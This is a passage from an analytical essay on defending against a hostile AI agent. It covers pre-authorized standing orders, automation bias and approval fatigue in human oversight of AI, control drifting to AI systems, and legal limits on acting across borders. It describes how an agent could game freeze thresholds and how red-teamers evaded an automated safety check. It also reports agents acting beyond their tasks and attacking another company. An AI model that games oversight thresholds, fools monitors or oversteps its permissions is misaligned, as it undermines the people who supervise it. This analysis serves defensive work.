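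Faster communication would also have brought mistaken orders to the pilots sooner. At about 10:30 Cheney authorized fighters to engage another aircraft near Washington, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. A second group of fighters, which the Secret Service had requested outside the normal chain of command, began taking off at 10:38. Those that took off from 10:42 onward had orders that let the lead pilot decide whether to shoot. The president and vice president later said they had not known about these fighters, so some pilots had more authority than the leaders believed, while others had less.

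Local offices did better with decisions they had the authority to make themselves. At 9:05, two minutes after the second plane hit the World Trade Center, the FAA's New York center closed its airspace to all flights.

### Deciding in advance

The main answer to the problem of speed is pre-authorization. As Drexler says of nuclear planning, it lets people who deliberate slowly provide for fast responses. Stock exchanges in the United States use it openly. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they halt all trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. (The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m.) Regulators and exchanges spent months agreeing on these numbers, and computers now apply them immediately.

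The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The threshold was already set, so nobody had to decide during the panic whether prices had fallen far enough to stop trading. Computers only applied the rule, and the pause gave people time to work out what shares were worth.

Much shorter pauses can help too. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. According to the US regulators' joint report, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds, too short a time for any committee to meet, and the price then began to recover. The market-wide halt was not triggered because it then required a fall of at least 10%, and the market fell about 9%. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and added pauses for individual shares.

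A standing order for defenders needs the same parts as the exchanges' rule: a trigger, an action, a limit, an expiry date and a review.

| Part | Market-wide trading halt | A possible order for the joint team |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The index falls 7% | A new account shares a payment card with the original forty and behaves like them |
| Action | Stop trading | Block its payments and disconnect its rented computers, but keep their contents as evidence |
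| Limit | 15 minutes, once a day at this threshold | 48 hours, at most two hundred accounts, no hospitals |
| Expiry | The current rule began as a pilot that needed renewal | The order lapses after 90 days |
| Review | A working group studied the halts of March 2020 | The officer sees each freeze within an hour, and an outsider checks a sample every month |

The expiry date matters because the attacker's abilities change. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half in 90 days. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI demands faster responses than US defense is prepared for. Their example is a submarine that the United States began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. They argue this point without measuring it, and their argument fits submarines better than standing orders,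 which officials can rewrite in an afternoon if that is someone's job.

### How standing orders fail

**Unforeseen cases.** The hijacking rules of 2001 were a form of standing order, and almost all their assumptions proved wrong. They relied on pilots to report a hijacking by radio or a special signal, but the hijackers controlled the cockpits and turned off the signaling equipment on three of the four planes. Boston's air traffic control staff did better by breaking the rules. A good order should therefore name someone who may depart from it and provide a mild temporary measure for cases it doesn't fit. For example, if the agent moves money through a hospital, then until the officer decides, the bank could delay payments to new recipients but let wages through.

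An automatic freeze does more good than harm on average if the chance that the alarm is right exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the damage that a correct freeze prevents and *C* is the cost of a mistaken one. Suppose a correct freeze saves $50,000. If a mistaken freeze costs an ordinary customer $2,000, the alarm needs to be right only about 4% of the time. If it instead stops a hospital's payments and costs $2 million, the alarm has to be right about 98% of the time. Pre-authorization therefore works best for actions that are mild and easy to undo. It is much harder to justify for shooting down an aircraft, as the medical helicopter shows.

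An adversary who learns what triggers an automatic response can stay just below the threshold or set it off on purpose. China's stock trading halts show how a known threshold can change behavior even when nobody intends harm. A rule that took effect on January 4, 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on January 7, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.

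A hostile agent could do something similar deliberately. It might use a card from the original forty accounts to pay small bills for two hundred honest customers and imitate its own usual behavior on their accounts, so that the joint team's system would freeze them all. That would use up the team's limit, and the agent could then open new accounts of its own. The team can make this harder by requiring a second sign from an independent source, such as the bank, and by varying the exact threshold. It would have to keep the threshold secret from customers but show it to the outside reviewer.

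Raising the limit would not solve the problem, because the agent could then get more innocent customers' accounts frozen. When the system reaches its limit, the case has to go back to a person, so the team needs someone on call who can decide within minutes at any hour. But an officer who gets these requests every night may start approving them out of habit.

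## Does control pass from the overseers to the AI without anyone deciding it?

Drift occurs when real control gradually passes from people to AI components while formal authority does not change. For example, an officer who approves every freeze out of habit still has full formal authority over the joint team's system and still signs each freeze, but the system now makes the decisions.

When control drifts from the overseers to the AI, no document records it, so defenders have to look for it in the results. They can test for it by asking whether the outcomes would differ without human approval. For example, if a system would have frozen the same accounts without an officer's approval, the officer doesn't control the freezes.

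An officer's changes to the outcomes count only if they serve the team's aim, because overriding recommendations at random would change the outcomes too. An officer who approves everything because every recommendation is right will look unnecessary, at least until the system makes a mistake. The system's developers may also work more carefully because they know somebody will check, and comparing approvals would miss that benefit.

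### 600 freezes in eight hours

Suppose that during an eight-hour shift, the system sends the officer 600 recommendations to freeze accounts. That leaves 48 seconds for each, without breaks. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, 12 of the accounts belong to honest customers. The officer overrides 1% of the recommendations, or six, and three of those overrides are correct. Nine of the 12 honest customers still lose access to their money, and the three mistaken overrides leave the hostile agent's accounts open.

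The officer's approval changes six outcomes, but the team makes 12 mistakes with or without it. With it, nine of the mistakes are wrong freezes and three are wrong overrides.

The officer's review may make the results worse. If each correct freeze saves $50,000 and each mistaken one loses $2,000, catching three errors saves $6,000, while three wrong overrides cost $150,000. But if one of the errors caught was the $2 million freeze of a hospital's account, the review was well worth doing. So the team would probably do better to have the officer spend ten minutes on each of the 48 cases where a mistake would be most expensive, and to stop claiming that a person reviews the rest.

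### Why competent people stop checking

Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's advice automation bias. It leads people to miss problems the machine didn't point out (errors of omission) and to follow advice that is wrong (errors of commission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. It found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

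In a typical experiment, volunteers in a flight simulation steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitors the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. They overlook more of these missed faults when the automation has been consistently reliable than when its reliability varies. They do much better when monitoring the gauges is their only job. This suggests that complacency is a reasonable way to divide attention rather than laziness, though it fails when the automation misses a fault. A system therefore becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more reliable, because the officer has less reason to check it.

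These were mostly short sessions in which nobody could get hurt, but similar problems have occurred in war. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On April 2, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

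A person approved the launch against the Tornado, but a fully automatic battery would probably have fired at it too. According to the inquiry, the plane's flight path was changing, so the software would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. The crew could have changed the outcome, but only by acting against their training. Automation bias was not the only cause, because the missing identification signal also contributed. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving Patriot operators more control.

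### Do people read what they approve?

AI agents ask for far more approvals than a missile battery does. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked users for approval by default before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove users were careless, because most of the actions were probably harmless.

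The company therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

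| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In a version of the counterfactual test, removing the testers' approval but keeping the automated check would change the outcome for 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

The testers also got worse as they went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The officer with 600 recommendations a day would reach the fiftieth after 40 minutes.

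Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people might be more careful with their own work. But an independent 2026 user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that people's caution is limited even then. In one part of the study, participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. The agent still carried out 148 actions beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

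Many people turn off an AI agent's requests for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

Experienced users of an AI agent seem to switch from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which is evidence that oversight doesn't simply decline. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This may well be a better way to supervise a programmer's assistant, whose mistakes the user can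 often undo. It would help the joint team less, because the system can freeze two hundred accounts before anybody interrupts it.

### A second AI, and some deliberate mistakes

An independent AI critic, a separate system that looks for faults in the recommendations, has the best figures of any remedy. If it caught 89% of the 12 wrong freezes, it would catch 10 or 11, compared with the officer's three. This comparison favors the critic, because a wrongly frozen account is harder to recognize than a clearly dangerous command, and the critic would also raise false alarms.

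A hostile agent would also try to fool the critic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. A critic that runs on the same model as the system it checks may make the same mistakes, so the team should use a different model for the critic if it can.

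Adding a critic doesn't give control back to the officer and, if anything, moves more of the work to machines. But the team delegates that work openly if it announces that a critic checks routine freezes and that people write the critic's rules. Control would drift to the machines if the team instead kept the officer's signature on all 600 freezes and treated it as the safeguard.

Planted test cases can show how reliably the officer catches errors before signing. The team could mix 30 recommendations it knows are wrong into the daily 600, with safeguards so that approving one has no effect. If the officer catches eight, the officer probably catches about a quarter of the real errors too. At 48 seconds each, the tests would take only 24 minutes. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that planted cases can measure attention, since its 97% approval rate could not have shown how closely people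 were checking.

Planted cases may also improve attention, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. With 30 planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations the officer sees would rise from 2% to almost 7%. However, the planted cases have to look like real ones, or the officer will only learn to spot the tests.

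### Who writes the menu?

An officer can read everything the system presents and still have little control, if the system selects what to present. Suppose it offers three plans that all freeze accounts at the bank and don't mention the laboratory supplier. The officer's choice changes the outcome, so the approval passes the counterfactual test. But the system has already excluded the option of holding the shipment, perhaps only because all its past cases came from banks.

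For this sort of reason, Drexler wanted competing systems to write and criticize the options. The form of the request also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. This may reveal very little. For example, a request to run a program's setup file looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains.

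People object more often when they get something they can judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans and single actions differ in other ways, and users may reject a plan because they changed their minds. Still, the joint team would probably get more real decisions from an officer who reviews five plans a day than from one who reviews 600 accounts.

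The team can also apply the counterfactual test to the menu. For a sample of cases, an investigator who has not seen the system's options could write a plan, and the team could add it to the menu without labeling it. If the officer often picks the investigator's plan, the system has been leaving out things that people want. This would take little effort to try, but it requires investigators who can still write such a plan.

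### Skills that fade

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Doctors examine the colon with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

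The drop was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove it. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the tool.

A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload, and three months is a short time. Specialists also disagree about how general the effect is. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, interprets the results as a sign that doctors keep learning while using AI tools. So AI assistance may well weaken a skill within months, but it doesn't always.

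Fading skills would reinforce the officer's habit of approving recommendations. An officer who hasn't traced an account by hand for a year is less able to recognize a bad recommendation, and so has even less reason to spend time checking. The team would also have nobody to take over if its AI services failed, as Hugging Face's did when its first choice of models refused to help in the middle of an emergency.

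Decades ago, aviation researchers worried that automation could weaken pilots' ability to return to manual control. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss this concern in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. One proposed remedy was adaptive automation, which hands a task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman and two other researchers tested a version of it in 1996. Some volunteers in a flight simulation took over the gauge monitoring for ten minutes midway through the experiment. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than volunteers who had never taken over.

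That is decent evidence that drills help people pay attention during the same day. It doesn't show that an hour of manual tracing each month would preserve an investigator's skill for years. Drills also show whether the work can continue without AI.

### Limits that only move outward

An institution also gives up control when it relaxes a rule because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the joint team lets its system freeze up to 200 accounts and raises the limit by 10% after every month without a serious complaint. After a year without one, the limit is about 628, though nobody decided to triple it. A month without serious complaints is weak evidence that a higher limit is safe, especially if the hostile agent has been waiting.

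Users of AI agents make similar changes. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. According to Anthropic, the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that an "always allow" option silently widens what the user trusts.

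Repeated approvals are also weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the joint team's system took 10,000 approvals as proof that its limits were too tight, it could be wrong, because the officer may have been approving requests out of fatigue.

The team's standing order expires after 90 days, so if nobody renews it, the limit falls to zero instead of staying where it was. There is little direct evidence on whether this works for AI. The closest is the study in which users wrote their own rules, and it is discouraging about advance decisions in general. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled anything beforehand, while the other 114 told the agent to ask later. People who put off decisions when writing a rule may do the same when renewing it.

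Renewal would therefore need a condition that an inattentive person can't meet just by signing. The team could require the officer to have caught at least half of the planted errors in the previous quarter, and otherwise cut the limit back to two hundred. That would tie the system's authority to a measure of supervision, whereas a month without complaints may only mean that nobody noticed a problem.

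### An aim that nobody gave the system

Several bounded services can together pursue an aim that none of them has individually. Suppose the joint team uses three services, and each does what its developers asked. One scores accounts and learns from the freezes that the officer approved. Another drafts the recommendations, and its developers adjust it to reduce rejections. The third reads complaints and lowers the priority of accounts similar to those whose owners complained.

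After a few months, the three services mostly recommend freezing the accounts of people who rarely complain, such as recent immigrants who don't speak the bank's language well. The officer rarely rejects these cases, so the scoring service learns to find more of them. The hostile agent can exploit this by filing loud complaints in the names of its invented customers. The combined system now avoids trouble for the bank instead of stopping the agent, although nobody chose that aim and nobody could see it from any single recommendation.

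Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services might come to behave like an agent through their interactions, and current products have a simpler form of this risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent can do something the user has forbidden by taking a series of actions that are each permitted. Approving each action separately cannot prevent this. Someone with a complete log could discover it, but only if they were willing to piece the actions together.

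The paper tests a monitor that does this work for the reviewer. It restates what the user wanted, ties the review to the exact action, and explains what that action would complete. When the monitor could block actions, it sharply reduced harmful effects. When it only advised people, they understood the situation better and decided faster than people who saw a log with the same evidence. They also seemed to approve fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

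For the joint team, such a monitor might show that 70% of this month's freezes affected one neighborhood. But it would flag this only if someone had already thought about which combined effects the team would find unacceptable.

### When oversight makes things look safe

If people often fail to supervise AI systems, laws that require them to do so may cause harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed some 40 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also found that the policies still legitimize the algorithms, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it.

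Part of the problem is time. Human reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Green (quoted in Hindi, 2025). In the example, the bank could truthfully tell the nine customers whose accounts it wrongly froze that a trained officer had approved every freeze. That would make the officer responsible for a mistake they had little chance of catching in 48 seconds.

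Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the plan. This fits defense against hostile AI reasonably well, except that publishing the details could help the adversary. A court or legislative committee could instead review the joint team's test results in private.

The worked example suggests that a bad reviewer can be worse than having none, even though someone who signs can be questioned later and might catch the hospital. A false sense of security may also keep the team from paying for a critic or better training.

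An auditor who looks at the right cases can tell which situation an agency is in. Someone who checks only the six overrides will find that half were correct but learn nothing about the nine errors the officer approved. An auditor who also checks 60 of the 594 approvals each day will find about one error on average, and none on almost four days in ten. Over a month, 20 such audits would find about 18 errors, enough to show that the officer was missing most errors. These figures are only arithmetic, and there is much less evidence that agencies change course after an unfavorable audit.

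### Drift on a larger scale

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people both because people influence them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect all of them for long. If AI does the work instead, governments have less reason to care what people want, and voting may continue with little effect.

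Control can pass to AI systems even if none of them seeks power. Each company or agency hands over a little more because AI is cheaper or faster, and those that refuse fall behind. Losing control in one area can also weaken it in another. For example, companies that profit from AI can use their money to lobby against rules that would limit it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

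Their discussion of security forces applies to the proposal to let institutions hold the goals. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that depends on them has to take that into account. A security agency with 500 investigators has 500 people who might object to an unlawful freeze or notice that the aim has changed. If AI services replace all but five of them, the agency keeps its mandate and its director but loses most of the people who might do either. The agents in the July 2026 attack rarely refused anything, so AI staff may not provide the same check.

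The thesis is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured the process from beginning to end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People also sometimes take control back. The Defense Science Board wanted more human control after the Patriot deaths, and OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But both responses followed a visible disaster. Drift that makes an agency slightly worse every month may never cause one, and then nothing would prompt anyone to reverse it.

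Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A security agency could similarly apply the counterfactual test and publish how often human approval improved the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss laws that require human oversight, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such a law costs, the greater the incentive to get around it. The laws would also help much less if only some countries adopted them. A country that keeps people in charge might have slower defenses than a neighbor that doesn't, and a hostile agent can rent computers in both.

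## Who may act across borders, and where does the authority end?

A hostile agent can rent a computer abroad in minutes, but police who pursue it there may be breaking the law. In the invented case, the joint team works in the United States and has traced the agent's copies to Canada, France, the United Kingdom and China. Most run on rented servers, but in Canada the agent has broken into office computers. No government sent the agent, and its builder is unknown.

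The easiest remedy is for a cloud provider to suspend a customer who breaks its terms. This needs no police powers, and the provider can do it whichever country the server is in, because the rules about borders mainly restrict governments. Legal problems arise when a provider refuses or doesn't answer, or when the copies run on hacked machines, because the team would then have to enter foreign computers and delete the copies itself.

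### Entering a foreign server

A country may pass laws about what people do abroad, but its power to enforce them, called enforcement jurisdiction, generally ends at the border unless the other country agrees. For example, an FBI agent can't search an office in Paris on an American warrant. According to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, entering computers abroad without permission violates sovereignty even if investigators only want to trace or stop an attack.

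The best-known attempt to apply such rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which is not legally binding. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Under its test, a state's remote operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage or loss of function there, or if it interferes with or takes over work that belongs to the other government. Policing is such work, so the experts thought that police who take over a criminal network's control server abroad to collect evidence violate sovereignty, even if they break nothing.

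Governments disagree about how much it takes to violate sovereignty. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* collects their statements, including those of France, China and Canada. Just Security quotes the British view from a speech by Jeremy Wright, then attorney general.

| Country | Published view | Deleting the agent's copies without permission |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Any effect that another state produces in France by digital means is a breach | A breach |
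| China (2021) | Unauthorized penetration of networks may be a breach | Probably a breach |
| Canada (2022) | Negligible effects are not a breach, and having to reinstall an operating system probably isn't one either | Probably not a breach, unless it causes significant harm |
| United Kingdom (2018) | International law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty online, only one against prohibited intervention | Probably not a breach |

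The team could therefore delete the same program in the same way in all four countries and commit a legal wrong against only two of them. According to Chatham House, a 2017 memorandum by the US Defense Department's outgoing general counsel took a position similar to the British one. In many other countries, the team's lawyers would have less guidance. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions, five had published none, and the rest relied on a joint EU statement.

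These views are also limited to international law. An American officer who deletes files stored in London may commit a crime under British law, whatever the British government's position on sovereignty.

### Nobody to hold responsible

If another government had sent the agent, the United States could consider countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may use against a state that has wronged it. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the usual statement of the rules, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make that state meet its obligations. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and give notice before taking them, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.

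A state is responsible for its own officials and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An agent that nobody sent fits neither category, so the team has no state to take countermeasures against. Self-defense is no easier to invoke, because it requires an armed attack. Attribution can also take longer than the attack. It took nine days to identify the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

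The team can still tell the four governments what is happening on their territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights, a duty lawyers call due diligence. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* includes an Austrian example in which hackers in state A encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry. B cannot show that A is behind the attack, but it notifies A, which refuses to investigate and so violates its duty. Denmark adds that such a failure may justify countermeasures, so a government that ignores the team's warning can commit the wrongful act that countermeasures require and that was missing before.

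France, Germany, Japan and at least nine other states treat the duty as binding online. The United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. Even where it binds, it requires little. The African Union's statement limits it to attacks that a state knows or should know about, and to measures within that state's means. The Czech Republic would apply it only when the victim suffers serious consequences.

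Due diligence is also a duty to try, so a government that makes a reasonable effort and fails has not broken it. Suppose French police visit the hosting company the day after the team's warning and find an empty server, because the agent left 20 hours ago. France has still met its duty. An agent that moves every hour could stay ahead of four honest governments without any of them breaking the law.

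### Necessity

One defense does not depend on finding a responsible state. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state may plead necessity for an otherwise illegal act if four conditions hold:

- The act protects an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It is the only way to do so.
- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community.
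- The state that acts did not contribute to the situation.

The plea is also unavailable if the obligation in question rules it out. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains that states can use the plea against private attackers, and that it can excuse acts that violate the rights of innocent states. Norway has said that a victim may, under certain conditions, disrupt an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country. Germany would let a state act before it knows where an attack came from, as long as it keeps trying to find out. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system among essential interests. Sweden expects that the plea will rarely succeed.

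*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a law-review essay on the Tallinn Manual, observed that necessity had attracted little attention compared with the two remedies in its title. Necessity may be the most useful of the three for an agent without a state.

Necessity would still do little for the joint team. Small thefts from one bank's customers do not endanger the banking system. The laboratory order might pose a grave peril, but the team doesn't know what it is for, and the Czech Republic requires that the available evidence clearly establish the danger. Entering a server in Lyon is also not the "only way" if the French police are willing to do it. By the time all the conditions hold, the order may have shipped. Necessity is a rule for emergencies, but most of the work against a patient agent consists of small steps taken early, such as the twentieth weekly search.

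The condition about contributing could be disputed if the agent had escaped from an American laboratory. Other governments might object that the United States had helped to create the emergency by regulating its AI companies too lightly. That objection would probably fail if officials had no warning, because a company's mistake is not automatically its government's. It would be harder to dismiss if they had known about the danger for months. The articles also leave open whether a state that pleads necessity has to pay for the damage, so the United States might owe compensation if a deletion broke a hospital's computers in Lyon.

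### Consent in advance

Consent avoids most of these problems. If France permits the team to delete the copies on French servers, the deletion is lawful within the limits of that permission. France can also consent in advance, which is an international form of pre-authorization. For example, two countries could agree that either may isolate a rented server in the other for 48 hours if the server is running a known hostile agent. The country that acts would have to report it within an hour and could not touch hospital systems.

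Such an agreement would have to work both ways, and US officials might object to French police disabling a server in Virginia. It would also have to cover enough countries. Suppose the copies are spread evenly across Canada, France, the United Kingdom and China, and the team deletes those in the first three countries within the same hour while China considers the request. A quarter of the copies survive. If the agent doubles their number every six hours, it replaces its losses in 12 hours. The slowest government therefore strongly affects the result, unless defenders can keep the surviving copies from obtaining new machines.

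### How long it takes to ask

The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance. An American prosecutor who wants a British hosting company's records writes a request, which the Justice Department reviews and sends to the British Home Office. Officials there review it again and pass it to the British police or prosecutors, who may need a court order. The records return the same way. This can take months or years, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) notes, and criminals use the time to move money and destroy servers. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, long enough for an agent that moves once an hour to move about 7,000 times.

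Borders hinder even local cases. According to a statement on Dutch investigations in the Cyber Policy Portal, police often find data stored abroad even when the suspect and the victim are both in the Netherlands.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, speeds up the urgent step of preserving evidence. Each of the about 80 countries that have joined keeps a 24-hour contact point and can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the formal request is processed. A preservation request protects the evidence but doesn't stop the agent from running.

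A second protocol to the convention, which opened for signature in 2022, would let authorities ask foreign providers directly for a customer's identity. For records of when and with whom a customer communicated, governments would aim to serve an order within 45 days and give the provider up to 45 more, for a total of 90 days instead of ten months. The protocol also provides a faster procedure for emergencies, but only when there is a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, so the thefts from the bank would not qualify. It takes effect after five ratifications, and by mid-2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified.

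The CLOUD Act of 2018 gives the United States a faster way to get data from companies under its jurisdiction. An American provider must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. The act also allows agreements under which each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. An agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022, and one with Australia in 2024. So the team could probably get the British records fairly quickly, whether an American or a British company holds them.

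The UN convention against cybercrime could eventually reach countries that never joined the Budapest Convention, such as China. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports that it provides for fast preservation of data and a 24-hour contact network. The article counted 95 signatures and three ratifications in early November 2026. Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan had ratified it. UNODC states that the convention needs 40 parties, so it was 37 short. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record it was still reviewing the text.

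China and Russia already want to add offenses to the UN Cybercrime Convention, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). China would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and offenses involving historical content. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap before anyone adds offenses. Governments have also not agreed on how independent organizations may take part in the convention's meetings.

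Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention is neutral about technology, so it can cover crimes that involve AI. But cybercrime treaties mostly define offenses as intentional acts, and it may turn out that no person intended an AI agent to steal. This would matter little at first, because investigators can ask for help before they know who is responsible, but it could become a problem months later if the evidence shows that nobody was responsible.

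Governments use all these arrangements mainly to share evidence. A government may seize a server at another's request, but it does so under its own law. None of the treaties gives the joint team a general right to stop a program abroad.

### What the team may do at home

American law also divides the work. The bank may not enter the agent's rented servers to delete it, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bans unauthorized access to computers, with no exception for victims who hack back. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some hacking back, but Congress passed neither. The ban makes practical sense because attackers often work through other people's machines. If the bank struck back at the agent's copies in Canada, it would hit the offices whose computers the agent had taken over.

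The FBI can enter computers remotely with a warrant. Until 2016, a judge could usually approve searches only within the judge's own district, which was a problem when nobody knew where the computer was. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) discusses the change to Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules, which now lets a judge approve a remote search when someone has concealed the computer's location. The rule also allows a single warrant for hacked computers in five or more districts.

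However, an American judge cannot give permission on behalf of France. In 2015, before the change, the FBI used one warrant from Virginia to search more than 8,000 computers that had visited a hidden child-abuse site. The computers turned out to be in 120 countries.

The FBI has since used warrants to clean infected computers as well as search them. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left small programs behind as back doors. Thirty-eight days after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, on April 9, a court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove the back doors that remained on hundreds of servers in the United States. The FBI sent each program a command to delete itself and told the owners afterwards. It did not repair the flaw the hackers had used or look for other malicious software.

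The PlugX cleanup that ended in January 2025 crossed borders properly. PlugX is a spying program that the Justice Department linked to hackers working for China. It received commands from a server whose address the French company Sekoia had acquired in September 2023, and it had a command for deleting itself. French authorities began the cleanup in July 2024, and the FBI worked with them to remove PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States under nine successive warrants. Sekoia let each of the other governments decide whether to clean the computers in its own country.

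This is good evidence that courts and several governments can approve the same technical action without giving up control of it. But it took about 16 months from the purchase of the address to the end of the American cleanup, and PlugX did not resist removal. A hostile agent would probably not delete itself on command.

Once a copy leaves the country, the military may take over from the FBI. An 1878 act largely keeps the army out of domestic policing. US Cyber Command acts under military law, while the NSA and CIA work under intelligence law, which has separate rules about approval and reports to Congress. In 2018 Congress authorized military action against sustained cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but that authorization does not cover an agent without a state. The president can order such an operation under other powers, and Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot,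 a criminal network of infected computers, in 2020. If the agent moves from Virginia to Paris and back in an afternoon, the officials responsible for it and the rules they follow could change twice.

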